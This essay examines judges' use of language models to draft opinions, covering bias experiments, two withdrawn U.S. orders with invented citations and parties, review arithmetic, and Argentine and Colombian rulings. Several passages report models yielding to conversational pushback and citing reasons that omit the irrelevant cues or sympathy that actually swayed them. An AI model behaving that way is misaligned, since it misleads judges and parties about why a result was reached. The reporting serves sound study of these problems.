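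Some of this is what a court should want, because a judge who never changes their mind after hearing an argument isn't giving the parties a hearing. Suttle and Lillis had no human judges to compare with, so they can't say whether the models are more easily swayed than a judge would be. A low score can also mean that a model can't tell strong arguments from weak ones. This appears to be why GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest score of all on its minimal reasoning setting. Its answer changed in 58 percent of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the two parties and their arguments.

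Swapping the order has no legal significance, but it changed some results for every model. The larger commercial models were affected least, with different results in 11 to 18 percent of cases. These were deliberately hard cases, though, with the strongest advocate against the weakest.

When a judge tests a draft by arguing with the model, whether the model changes its answer can depend on how the argument is presented. On its higher reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11 percent of trials when it read one argument against its earlier answer in a fresh session, and in 55 percent when the same argument came as a reply in the same conversation. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to switch in conversation, so judges can't assume that all models behave alike. If a judge talks Claude out of its first answer, the switch may show only that Claude tends to change its answer when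 challenged in conversation.

### One accident, two opinions

The accident case also shows why a persuasive draft proves little. Suppose Gary Rodgers is driving his friend Beatrice Parker in Kansas when the accident happens, and both live in Nebraska. The case is in South Dakota, whose courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. A model asked to rule for Parker could write:

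> Both parties live in Nebraska, and their friendship is centred there. A cap on damages decides who bears the cost of an injury, and the state where both parties live has the greater interest in that question. The crash could as easily have happened in another state. Nebraska law applies, and Parker recovers $750,000.

A model asked to rule for Rodgers could write:

> The injury and the driving that caused it both occurred in Kansas. In personal injury cases, courts ordinarily start with the law of the place of injury. People who drive in a state can expect its law to govern accidents there. Kansas law applies, and Parker recovers $250,000.

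The opinion for Parker is correct by the experiment's definition, because South Dakota's precedents favor the law of the state where both parties live. But a competent lawyer could have written either opinion, and a busy judge who saw only the one for Rodgers might well sign it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a convincing draft should reassure the signer. Say a judge's vote is right 70 percent of the time in cases this close. A clerk can write a convincing opinion for a right result 95 percent of the time and for a wrong one 33 percent of the time. If the clerk succeeds, the chance that the vote was right is:

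(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.33) = 0.87

Suppose a model also succeeds in writing a draft 95 percent of the time when the result is right, and 90 percent of the time when it is wrong. The chance that the vote was right is then 0.71, barely more than before the drafting. Even if the two drafts were word for word the same, the clerk's would be better evidence, because the clerk would often have failed to write one for the wrong result.

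Real clerks can also argue either side, and some would hide the weak point, so the true gap between clerks and models may be smaller. The gap also depends on the law, because persuasive drafts are least informative where the law leaves the most room for judgment. In Wyoming, by contrast, a court must apply the law of the place of the accident. An opinion that applied Nebraska law to a crash in Kansas would have to invent an exception, and a judge who knows the rule would probably notice.

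Careful reading only partly solves this problem. Suttle and Lillis gave two law graduates 180 pairs of model-written arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and asked which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, hardly more than would be expected by chance.

### Reasons that did not produce the result

None of the 31 judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy when they explained their rulings, although it evidently affected them. So judges don't always give the reasons that influenced them, and a model can't be expected to learn those reasons from published opinions that leave them out.

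GPT-4o did something similar when Posner and Saran told it to decide like a legal realist in the version where precedent supported the sympathetic defendant's conviction. It upheld the conviction, as it had in every earlier run of that version, but now explained the result in terms of accountability and the realities of modern warfare. The results were much the same in another test that asked for a ruling with no explanation, so writing reasons apparently did little to shape the decision.

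Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of an appeals judge. This time the defendant's character did affect the answers, and the explanations never mentioned it, so a party reading them would not have known about the effect. They say the new prompt brought the model closer to the judges, but by their own description the model was more likely to agree with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the reverse of what the judges did.

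The same thing happens outside law. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models compared pairs of answers to which the researchers had attached irrelevant cues, such as where an answer supposedly came from. The models often changed their verdicts because of the cues without acknowledging them. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks were everyday questions and creative writing, so the rates may not carry over to a court.

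Newer models work through a problem at length before they answer, but companies often don't show that working, so a judge can't use it to check how the model reached a result. In the free-speech cases, GPT-5.4 generated more hidden text than answer text. OpenAI's system returned at most a short summary of the hidden text, and when the prompt gave no guidance on method, the summary was empty in half the cases. Raina and colleagues didn't mark the summaries because the summaries may not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

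When a judge decides first and then asks for a draft, the model has no access to the judge's reasons unless the judge explains them. Otherwise it will supply whatever reasons fit the outcome. If the judge finds them convincing, the opinion will give reasons that the judge sincerely accepts but that didn't produce the vote. A judge can largely avoid this by writing down the grounds for the decision before asking for the draft, as Ginsburg did for her clerks. If the draft then relies on other grounds, the judge can strike them out or reconsider.

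### One drafter for many courts

Most people would agree that two parties with identical cases should get the same result. In the accident case, two passengers with the same injuries could have received $250,000 or $750,000 depending on which of the 61 federal judges decided each claim, whereas GPT-5 would have treated them alike. Pires and colleagues describe a study by Gazal Ayal and others that compared language models with 123 retired judges in two criminal cases. Sentences varied much less between models than between judges, and the difference could mean years in prison for a defendant.

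Courts that use the same model to draft decisions also share its errors. Suppose 100 courts face the same legal question, and each has a 10 percent chance of getting it wrong. If they work independently, about ten will be wrong, and the conflict between their rulings will alert lawyers and appeals courts. If all 100 sign drafts from one model that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the average number of errors is still ten, but there is a 90 percent chance that no court is wrong and a 10 percent chance that every court is wrong, with no conflict between their rulings.

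Panels are less reliable when their judges all rely on the same model. Three judges who each err independently 10 percent of the time will produce a wrong majority only 2.8 percent of the time. If all three follow the analysis of one model that errs 10 percent of the time, the panel will also be wrong 10 percent of the time. Real panels fall somewhere in between, because judges read the same briefs and talk to each other but keep some of the independence that is the reason for having three.

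Posner and Saran also argue that judges differ over how far to depart from a rule that gives a bad result, and that the law may develop partly through those differences. They gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a thought experiment in which five fictional judges disagree about a murder case. The model predicted that the five would split over the war crimes appeal. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the appeal itself under each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. If that holds for newer models, a court can't restore the variety among judges by telling a model to follow different philosophies.

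Uniform drafting would also give the companies that make models some influence over the law. Ho and Martin note that how a model interprets ordinary words depends on its makers' undisclosed training choices. ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve", for example, has been traced to workers in Nigeria and Kenya who helped train it and use the word more often. A judge who consulted a model on the plain meaning of a statute could adopt such a quirk without noticing, and if many judges used the same model, the quirk could become settled law.

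The uniformity is also less reliable than it sounds. When Posner and Saran reran GPT-4o later with identical settings, 24 of the 100 rulings came out differently, although the overall pattern held. If the order of the briefs can change the answer, two courts using the same model might still treat like cases differently, for a reason no judge could defend. Companies also withdraw models, as Google did with the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro while Suttle and Lillis were still working, and they had to finish with its successor. If a court system relied on one model for consistency, its drafting habits could change everywhere on the same day because of a company's release schedule.

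A court could keep much of the benefit by using models to find inconsistencies rather than to write every opinion. After the judges decided a case, a model could search for earlier rulings on similar facts and flag any that came out differently. The judges would then have to explain the difference or correct it, and they would still have reached their decision independently.

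## Whether the signer's review catches errors

Judges who use language models say they check the output before signing. On July 23, 2025, two federal trial judges in different states withdrew rulings with errors that could have been found by checking the case file or the cited decisions. Staff in both chambers had used AI, and outsiders noticed the errors in both rulings.

### Two withdrawn orders

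On June 30, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors who said the drug company CorMedix had misled them about its progress towards approval of a treatment. Three weeks later the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to him about a series of errors in the opinion, in a letter quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025). In three of the cases cited, the court had dismissed the suit, but the opinion reported the opposite. Numerous quotations didn't appear in the decisions they were attributed to.

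All three mistaken outcomes supported the result Neals had reached, so a reader who agreed with that result had little reason to doubt them. Above the Law reports that shareholders suing another company had already cited the opinion as persuasive authority by the time Lichtman wrote. Boing Boing's *Smell of AI on judge's opinion with made-up citations* (2025) reports that lawyers in a separate case had complained of the opinion's "pervasive and material inaccuracies".

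Neals withdrew the opinion the day after Lichtman's letter. His corrected opinion, in late August, again declined to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. In October, in response to questions from Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the case without telling anyone, although both his chambers and the law school prohibited it. He explained that every draft in his chambers is supposed to go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but someone docketed an early draft before that review.

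The other judge, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order of July 20 listed 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case and attributed to the law four phrases that it doesn't contain, including "critical race theory". It also cited sworn declarations from four people who don't appear in the record, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). Some of the false plaintiffs were real organisations, such as the Mississippi Library Association, so the list would have looked plausible to someone who didn't check it.

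The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version stamped as filed on July 20, although he had signed it on July 22, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. He then refused to put the original back on the public docket and called the mistakes "clerical". Grassley (2025) noted in a letter to Wingate that the court had recently made a lawyer in another of the judge's cases explain under oath how citations to nonexistent cases got into a brief.

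Wingate (2025) answered that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket". The docket lists the parties, so the order was wrong about some of the easiest facts to check. As in New Jersey, someone had docketed an early draft that had not been reviewed. Wingate said that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the legal reasoning or the result. That poorly describes the problem with the four declarations, because a judge who blocks a law before trial normally needs evidence that waiting would cause harm, which often comes from declarations.

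The corrected order had a false citation too. It relied on a federal appeals decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that doesn't exist. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation in July 2025, but it was still there when the case reached the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Mississippi. Wingate said the first order's errors came from a draft that had skipped review. That doesn't explain the second order, which his chambers issued after the state had told them what kind of errors to look for. Either nobody checked the replacement's citations or a reviewer missed the false one.

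On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out Wingate's later, longer-lasting injunction and gave the case to another judge. Its opinion called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The court also faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent, so the bad citations weren't its only concern. At oral argument, one appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't swayed the ruling, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. It is hard to see how an outsider could be confident of that. Neals reached the same result once the errors were gone, which could mean that the errors hadn't affected his decision, or that judges tend to stick with a result they have announced.

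Grassley asked Wingate to describe the review he and his staff had done and to explain each error separately. Wingate gave one cause for all the errors. Neither Wingate nor Neals said whether he had read the draft before it went out under his name.

### Weak review is older than AI

Both judges blamed a failure that could also have happened with a clerk's draft. Language models played no part in the new clerks' August dip in reliability, the two Dutch judges' preparation from a clerk's document alone, or the disappearance of corrections at the EU's Court of Justice.

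American trial judges also sign drafts by people they have much less reason to trust. A judge often asks the winning side's lawyer to draft the order, and some judges sign it word for word, a practice that appeals courts have criticised for decades. That lawyer wants the order to survive an appeal, and so has reason to leave out the weak points. If the judge adopts the draft unchanged, the losing side can't tell which parts the judge considered. And if the lawyer used a language model, an invented case can reach a signed order even if nobody in the judge's chambers uses AI.

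AI makes an unreviewed draft more dangerous. A clerk's first draft may have gaps, wrong page numbers and notes to look something up, but a clerk who has the file is unlikely to add 11 plaintiffs to the case. A person's early draft also tends to look unfinished, while a model's has complete sentences and properly formatted citations, so someone in a busy chambers could more easily mistake it for the final version. Neither judge said his draft was docketed for this reason, but it would explain why the same accident happened twice in one month.

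### What is known about how well judges check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It can lead people to act on false output, as when a judge keeps an invented declaration, or to miss something the output leaves out, as when a judge doesn't notice that a draft doesn't address the losing side's best argument.

To measure how often judges miss errors in AI drafts, a researcher would have to plant errors in some, give the drafts to sitting judges under normal time pressure, and count what they missed. Court records can't show this rate because they contain only the errors that somebody caught. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI produced invented material. It had 808 American cases by March 2026, according to *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026). The number of errors that nobody noticed could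 be small or very large.

The indirect evidence is mixed. The Polish examiners at first thought the models' judgments were valid, and Judge Beverly Martin discusses a clerk's draft less if it reaches the right result and reads clearly. That shortcut is sensible with a clerk, who has probably understood a case if they write clearly about it, but it is a bad one with a language model.

Some early adopters, however, evidently did check AI legal research, since they gave it up because checking took too long. The federal judges surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues also worried about invented cases. One called reports of them "terrifying", and another would seriously consider resigning after publishing an opinion with hallucinated citations, according to LawNext.

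This fear probably makes judges good at catching fake citations. A judge who has read about them will look up the cases, but may not think to compare the list of plaintiffs with the complaint. Fear also doesn't help a judge who doesn't know AI was involved. Nearly half of the judges surveyed said their court administration had offered no AI training. Only 16.7 percent of the district judges, the group that includes Neals and Wingate, had attended any.

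### How a better model can leave as many errors

A signer's review is more likely to become careless when the drafting tool is usually right than when it is obviously unreliable. The following numbers, invented because nobody has measured the real ones, illustrate how this can happen.

A court issues 1,000 decisions a year from AI drafts, and 10 percent of the drafts contain one serious error. Fifteen minutes of checking finds half of the errors, another 15 minutes finds half of those that remain, and so on. The number of errors that get through is:

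Missed errors = 1,000 × error rate × 0.5^(minutes per draft ÷ 15)

| Minutes per draft | Hours per year | Missed at a 10% error rate | Missed at 4% | Missed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 167 | 63 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 15 | 250 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| 30 | 500 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

With the 10 percent model, the judges spend 30 minutes on each draft and miss 25 errors a year. The court then buys a model with a 4 percent error rate. If the judges keep reading for 30 minutes, they miss only 10 errors. If they cut their reading to 15 minutes, they miss 20. At about 10 minutes they are back to 25, and if they read any less, signed decisions contain more errors than they did with the old model. The total falls only if the share of errors that judges miss grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the error rate fell by a factor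 of 2.5, so the share missed could rise from 25 percent to 62.5 percent before the gain disappeared.

The judges have a defensible reason to read less. Spending a 31st minute on every draft would take about 17 hours a year and catch roughly one more error with the first model, but less than half an error with the second. If judges stop reading when another minute per draft would catch only about one more error a year, they will stop at 10 minutes with the better model. They will save about 330 hours a year and still miss 25 errors, so the better model will save them time without reducing the number of errors they miss. That might be the right choice if they spend the saved hours on harder cases, since a judge on a court as busy as Martin's has less than three hours for each case.

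By the same reasoning, checking isn't worth the time once the error rate is below 2.5 percent. At 1 percent, the court would miss 10 errors if nobody read the drafts, fewer than the 25 it missed when judges spent 500 hours checking the worst model's drafts. But the judges would then be signing decisions they hadn't read.

To strike this balance, judges have to know the error rate, but they see only the errors they catch. At 10 minutes a draft they catch 15 of the 40, so the model seems to make errors in 1.5 percent of drafts. Judges who believe that figure will conclude that they can stop checking, and all 40 errors will get through, 15 more than with the worse model. The judges will not notice the increase.

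The calculation treats all errors as equally easy to find, which they aren't. Suppose that 80 of the first model's 100 errors are invented citations, of which judges catch 90 percent, and 20 are missing arguments, of which they catch 10 percent. They miss 26 errors in total. A new model that invents 20 citations instead of 80 but leaves out just as many arguments produces 40 errors, of which judges miss 20. Their catch rate has dropped from 74 percent to 50 percent, although they check as carefully as before. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove that judges have become careless, since the model may be making fewer of the errors that people are good at catching.

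AI can also free up time for checking. Judge Xavier Rodriguez wrote a 130-page set of findings in the usual way, then had an AI tool draft the findings for comparison. He estimates that with AI he could have produced and validated a ruling in two months instead of ten, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). A court that saves eight months on a ruling has time for someone to spend a week checking it against the record. But judges under pressure from a backlog may use all the saved time on the next case.

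### What each remedy would catch

In October 2025 the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that its interim guidance recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces. This is good advice, but it doesn't explain how to do the verification. At five minutes a citation, checking an opinion with 30 citations takes two and a half hours, not including time to check the facts. The errors in the two withdrawn orders are useful for testing more specific remedies. Nobody has run trials of these remedies, so the entries below are inferred from how each check works.

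| Remedy | Cited case doesn't exist | Real case, wrong outcome | Declaration not in the record | Important argument left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed copies of cited cases | Yes | Only if someone reads them | No | No |
| Citation-checking software | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Second clerk | Yes | Usually | If the clerk checks the file | Sometimes |
| Judge's own reasons, written first | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

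Wingate now has his staff print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the copies to the final draft. If his chambers had done this for the corrected order, they would have found that *Cousins* doesn't exist. The attached copies also show whether a draft is finished. Printing would do less to catch Neals's errors, because his three misreported cases were real and someone would have had to read them to find the mistakes.

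Software can check citations faster, but both judges mentioned that their citation checker now contains AI and that clerks have to verify its work. Rodriguez's staff run all AI text through the editing features in Microsoft Word and then through Westlaw or Lexis. That should catch most invented cases. None of these tools would have detected that four of Wingate's witnesses had never filed anything, unless someone also gave them the case file.

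Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. How much this helps depends on how independent the second review is. If each clerk misses a quarter of the errors and their misses are unrelated, only about 6 percent get past both. If the second clerk tends to trust the first, or finds the same errors hard to see, and misses 80 percent of what the first one missed, 20 percent get through, compared with 25 percent with one reader. In a chambers with only two clerks, each would have to check everything the other writes, and they would soon know which of them is careful, which could make their reviews less independent.

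Two readers who don't confer can also help estimate how many errors both missed. If they check the same 200 drafts, one might find 12 errors and the other 10, with six on both lists. The second reader found half of the errors the first reader found, so the second reader's 10 errors are probably about half of the total. That makes about 20 errors, of which the readers found 16 and missed about four. The estimate is too low if there are errors neither reader can detect, as a missing argument often would be. It would still give a court a better idea of the true error rate than a judge's impression does.

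Random audits serve the same purpose after the court has issued a decision, but they have to be fairly large. If 2.5 percent of signed decisions contain a serious error, an audit of 50 has a 28 percent chance of finding none, which would falsely reassure the court. With an audit of 200, that chance is less than 1 percent. At present the losing party does most of this checking, but only where it has a capable lawyer with a reason to complain. The state of Mississippi and a drug company had such lawyers, but a prisoner appealing without one probably wouldn't have found out that a cited case had gone the other way.

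Judges can also write down the result, the grounds and the main evidence before opening the draft. This gives them something to compare the draft with, though it won't catch a false citation. A judge who had listed the evidence for blocking the Mississippi law and then read the draft would have had a good chance of noticing four unfamiliar names.

Neals's main change was to put his oral ban on AI in writing. The intern had broken both that ban and the law school's. A written rule is clearer, but an intern who intends to hide AI use can still ignore it. Allison Goddard, the San Diego magistrate judge, told Bloomberg Government that judges don't realise how many of the students arriving in chambers learned to write with generative AI and assume that using it is fine. A ban can make review worse if staff hide their AI use, because the reviewer then assumes a person wrote the draft and doesn't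 look for AI mistakes. The D.C. Courts' policy instead makes whoever uses AI responsible for the accuracy of the result, so in Neals's chambers it would have made the intern responsible.

Threatening judges with discipline might work better than threatening their staff. In November 2026 the New York state senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill under which judges could face discipline if their orders contain "fabricated legal authority", according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). The newspaper describes such authority as statutes or case law that don't exist. *Cousins* would count. The wrong outcomes in Neals's opinion probably wouldn't, since the cases were real, and neither would Wingate's declarations, which are evidence rather than law. A judge worried about discipline would naturally spend the available checking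 time on fabricated authority, the kind of error that software already finds most easily.

None of these remedies directly prevents a draft from reaching the public docket before anyone has reviewed it, which is the failure both judges blamed. A court's filing system could refuse to accept an order until the judge had personally released that exact version. If the judges' accounts are complete, this would have stopped both original drafts. It wouldn't have stopped Wingate's corrected order, which he signed with the nonexistent case still in it.

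## What signing a draft makes the signer responsible for

Henry Wingate's corrected order relied on a case that doesn't exist, but Mississippi still had to obey it because his signature made it a court order, regardless of how closely he had read the text.

Judges and officials often promise to take full responsibility for what they sign, including text that a language model drafted. The promise can mean three different things:

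- The decision legally counts as the signer's, so the parties have to comply with it or appeal.
- The signer can explain the decision, including how the law and the evidence led to this result.
- Someone can punish the signer if the decision was careless or false.

Signing a draft only gives it legal effect. A judge who signs one unread binds the parties to a decision the judge couldn't explain. Agencies can end up in the same position. In a case before Colombia's Corte Suprema de Justicia, a man contesting his exam result at the national judicial school complained that the school had told an AI tool to defend its marking after the fact instead of considering his objections. If he was right, the school gave an official answer without anyone there working out whether his objections had merit.

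A judge can be punished over a signed draft only if a disciplinary body finds out what happened, decides that it broke a rule, and is willing to act against the judge.

Courts in Argentina and Colombia have ruled on judgments and drafts that AI helped write, but they disagree about what, if anything, was wrong with those documents.

### A chatbot's phrase in a robbery conviction

In June 2025 Carlos Richeri, a criminal judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The case rested largely on security camera footage from near the victims' flat and on an expert's report comparing the footage with the man, his clothes and his car. The defence appealed without mentioning AI, arguing that the footage and the report were unreliable and that the man had been working elsewhere that day.

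Three appeals judges looked up how Richeri had dealt with the objections to this evidence. Just above Point IV, the part of the judgment that rejected those objections, they found a stray line in Spanish: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste."

In October 2025 the appeals court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial (*Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025). Judge Carina Estefanía, who gave the leading opinion, objected that Richeri hadn't disclosed that he used AI or what he had asked it to do, so neither the parties nor the appeals judges could trace his reasoning. She also objected that he evidently hadn't checked the text properly, since he signed it with the chatbot's line still in it. Her third objection was that Point IV named people involved in the trial, which suggested that he had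 ignored the province's rule on anonymising data before giving it to an AI tool.

Estefanía also thought Richeri had probably delegated the decision itself. Chubut's code of criminal procedure forbids judges to delegate judicial functions to subordinate staff. Under the code, anything the staff do under such a delegation is void, and the judge is responsible for the consequences.

The evidence of delegation was weak. A chatbot that offers a "re-edited" text has presumably received or written an earlier version. Richeri may have written Point IV himself and asked the tool to remove the citations, or the tool may have written both versions. Only the conversation with the chatbot could show which happened, and the appeals judges didn't have it.

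### What an appeals court may look at

The prosecutors challenged the annulment, and on March 13, 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The ruling separates a judge's reasons, which an appeals court reviews, from the way the judge arrived at them. Deliberation is secret, so judges don't have to account for the materials they consulted.

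The court accepted that judges have a duty of office to follow Chubut's AI rules, but held that breaking them doesn't by itself void a judgment. Voiding a judgment requires a substantial violation of a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party, and the fact that nobody could reconstruct how Richeri produced Point IV established neither. The man therefore lost his new trial, but the court sent his appeal back to a newly composed panel to decide the defence's original arguments.

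This treats a chatbot much as courts already treat clerks. If undisclosed help were enough to void a judgment, many judgments drafted by clerks would be at risk, because judges rarely disclose that help either. The man also hadn't asked for an annulment. He wanted an acquittal for lack of evidence, and an appeals court can consider that without knowing who drafted Point IV.

The court repeated the requirement that human control be real and critical and come before the judgment. The weakness of the ruling is that this requirement is almost impossible to enforce on appeal if judges may keep their methods secret and appeals courts may look only at the finished text. Sound reasoning in an opinion is weak evidence of such control, since a model can write a competent opinion for either side.

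The Esquel appeals court looked for traces of AI. Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) points out in *Copiar y pegar* that this approach catches careless judges, but a judge who had delegated the whole decision and then deleted the chatbot's line would have gone unnoticed.

Another Argentine court applied a similar test of harm to a lawyer's filing. In Morón, near Buenos Aires, a defence lawyer filed a criminal appeal that still contained fragments of a chat with an AI tool. According to Diario Judicial (2026), the appeals court held that using AI was not a separate ground for annulment, and that the consequences depended on the quality of the arguments and whether anyone suffered harm.

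### Deciding before asking ChatGPT

In August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled on a judge's use of ChatGPT. A mother had gone to court to make a health insurer waive the fees for her autistic son's therapy and pay for his transport. A municipal judge ruled in her favour in December 2022. In January 2023, an appeals judge upheld that ruling and copied into his judgment some questions he had asked ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers.

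In the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the judges asked whether the appeals judge or an AI had decided the case, and whether the reasons given might be the product of hallucinations or bias. They concluded that the appeals judge had decided it. His judgment set out his thesis, the constitutional provisions that applied, a precedent with matching facts, and the conclusion that the fees were a barrier to the boy's healthcare. ChatGPT appeared in the judgment only after these points. According to Giammalva Bonfigli, the court also called on the judge to explain himself, and he insisted that he had used ChatGPT only after making up his mind.

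Giammalva Bonfigli objects that any judge can claim to have decided before consulting a model. The order of the paragraphs proves little too, because a judge can consult a model first and still write the judgment in the approved order. In this case there was some corroboration, because the appeals judge upheld a result that another judge had already reached. The result at least didn't originate in his conversation with ChatGPT. A judge who overturned a ruling after consulting a model would lack that corroboration.

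The judge's decision stood, apart from changes to the orders on fees and transport that were unrelated to AI. The court found that he hadn't fully met the principles of transparency and responsibility, even though he had published his questions and the answers. None of the ruling's six orders penalised him. Most dealt with the boy's care or with future practice. In one, the court told judges to follow twelve principles when they use AI, including human control and verification. In another, it told the body that administers the courts to circulate the ruling, and the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) did so with a plain-language guide.

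### A conviction waiting for the closing arguments

Colombia's Supreme Court dealt with a more troubling draft in late 2025. A man was on trial in Cali for sexual offences against a child under 14. Before closing arguments, his lawyers found a signed judgment in the court's digital file that weighed the witnesses' evidence, convicted him and sentenced him to 18 years, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*.

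According to *STP21973 2025* (2025), the trial judge explained that a staff member had uploaded the file by mistake, and that it was only a draft to which the judge still had to add the parties' closing arguments. This explanation doesn't help her much, because it means the draft was complete except for the arguments that should have been able to change its result.

The Supreme Court moved the case to another judge because the draft created reasonable doubt about the first judge's neutrality. The earlier steps of the trial remained valid. The court also found passages that appeared to come from generative AI. It held that AI can't weigh the evidence in a judge's place or draft decisions that involve conclusions about guilt.

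The judge seemed to have made up her mind too early, and the defect would have been the same if a clerk had written every word. Dutch administrative clerks often prepare the judgment before the hearing, which is defensible only as long as the judge is still willing to change the result. The signed sentence of 18 years suggests that this judge wasn't. AI makes the problem more likely, because a model can write a full judgment as soon as the last witness has finished, at almost no cost.

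### The same draft under different tests

Two other tests may become relevant. The first comes from a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. As Giammalva Bonfigli describes it, the court considered how much weight the automated result carries in a decision, not just who formally takes it. If the result largely settles the matter, data protection law treats the decision as automated even though a person signs it. The case did not concern court judgments, so applying the test to them is Bonfigli's extension.

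The other is a draft regulation that the highest court of Buenos Aires province released for consultation in June 2026. According to Petrillo's *La Corte bonaerense advirtió a jueces*, the draft would forbid judges to delegate to AI the decision, the weighing of evidence or the construction of the legal reasoning behind a ruling.

Suppose a civil judge signs a ruling with sound reasons that a model wrote, and doesn't disclose the model's role. The judge may have decided the case before asking the model for reasons, or may have asked the model for a result and agreed with it. The table shows how each court's approach would apply to these facts, which none of the courts has considered.

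| Approach | Judge decides, then the model writes the reasons | Model proposes the result, then the judge agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Chubut's highest court | Stands | Stands unless someone can prove delegation |
| Esquel appeals court (reversed) | Probably void, because the judge hid the use of AI | Void |
| Colombia's Constitutional Court | Stands, with criticism for the secrecy | In doubt |
| Buenos Aires draft regulation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
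| EU Court of Justice, by analogy | Probably a human decision | Possibly an automated decision |

A signed ruling looks the same whether the judge or the model decided the case. The Colombian and European approaches depend on this difference, which a losing party usually can't see, let alone prove. The Buenos Aires draft avoids the problem by forbidding both practices, but that would forbid what careful judges such as Xavier Rodriguez do when they settle on a judgment and then have a model draft the ruling. Chubut's approach is the easiest to apply, because an appeals court needs only the text, but it also poses the least risk to a judge who delegated everything.

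### Who has been punished

Lawyers who file invented citations now face penalties. Colombia's Supreme Court fined one lawyer 15 times the monthly minimum wage in 2026, according to El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema toma decisión histórica*. He had filed ten false references, some of them in the document meant to correct the earlier ones.

Judges have fared better, at least in the Argentine and Colombian cases. The Colombian appeals judge received criticism but no penalty. The court took the Cali judge off her case to protect the defendant, not as discipline.

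When the Esquel appeals court annulled Richeri's judgment, it also referred his conduct to the province's highest court. According to Giammalva Bonfigli, that referral survived the reversal. On November 19, 2026, the council that handles complaints against Chubut's judges shelved a misconduct case against Richeri that didn't concern the AI judgment. Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) reports that the charges were about selling courses online, posts on social media and failing to step aside from a case.

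There are good reasons not to punish judges for every bad paragraph. A judge who fears losing the job may write what the disciplinary body wants to read, and the parties are entitled to a judge free from that pressure. The Superior Tribunal in Chubut relied on judicial independence when it held that judges need not account for the materials they use.

If an appeals court can't ask how a judge produced a judgment and a disciplinary body seldom does, then "the judge is fully responsible" means little more than that the judgment is legally the judge's. A losing party who takes this as a promise that someone will answer for mistakes has misunderstood it.

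### The case for holding the signer fully responsible

The simplest argument for the rule is that under it there is always someone to hold responsible. A person who loses a case because of an invented declaration shouldn't have to find out which company trained the model, which office bought it and who typed the instruction. The signer is also the last person who can stop a bad draft. A judge who knows no excuse will be accepted has reason to read the draft carefully or write without AI.

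Giammalva Bonfigli gives a more demanding version of this argument. He asks why a judge may sign a clerk's draft but not a model's, and considers three answers: the clerk is an official subject to discipline, the clerk knows the case file, and the judge supervises the clerk. He finds none decisive. Some judges sign clerks' drafts without reading them, and a judge could check a model's draft carefully. The second answer is also quickly becoming outdated, since tools such as Brazil's ChatJT can read the file.

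He thinks it matters most whether anyone can verify that the judge exercised critical control. Clerks work inside an institution that makes verification at least possible, while a judge's private use of a chatbot leaves nothing to examine. He therefore wants judges to declare expressly that they have reviewed AI-generated content and that they adopt the reasoning as their own. He accepts that the declaration wouldn't prove the review took place.

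A written declaration that the judge reviewed the text adds little to the signature's legal effect, but it could make punishment easier. A judge who signs a bad draft can call it an oversight, but if they also declared that they had reviewed it and a chatbot's line is still in the text, the declaration looks false.

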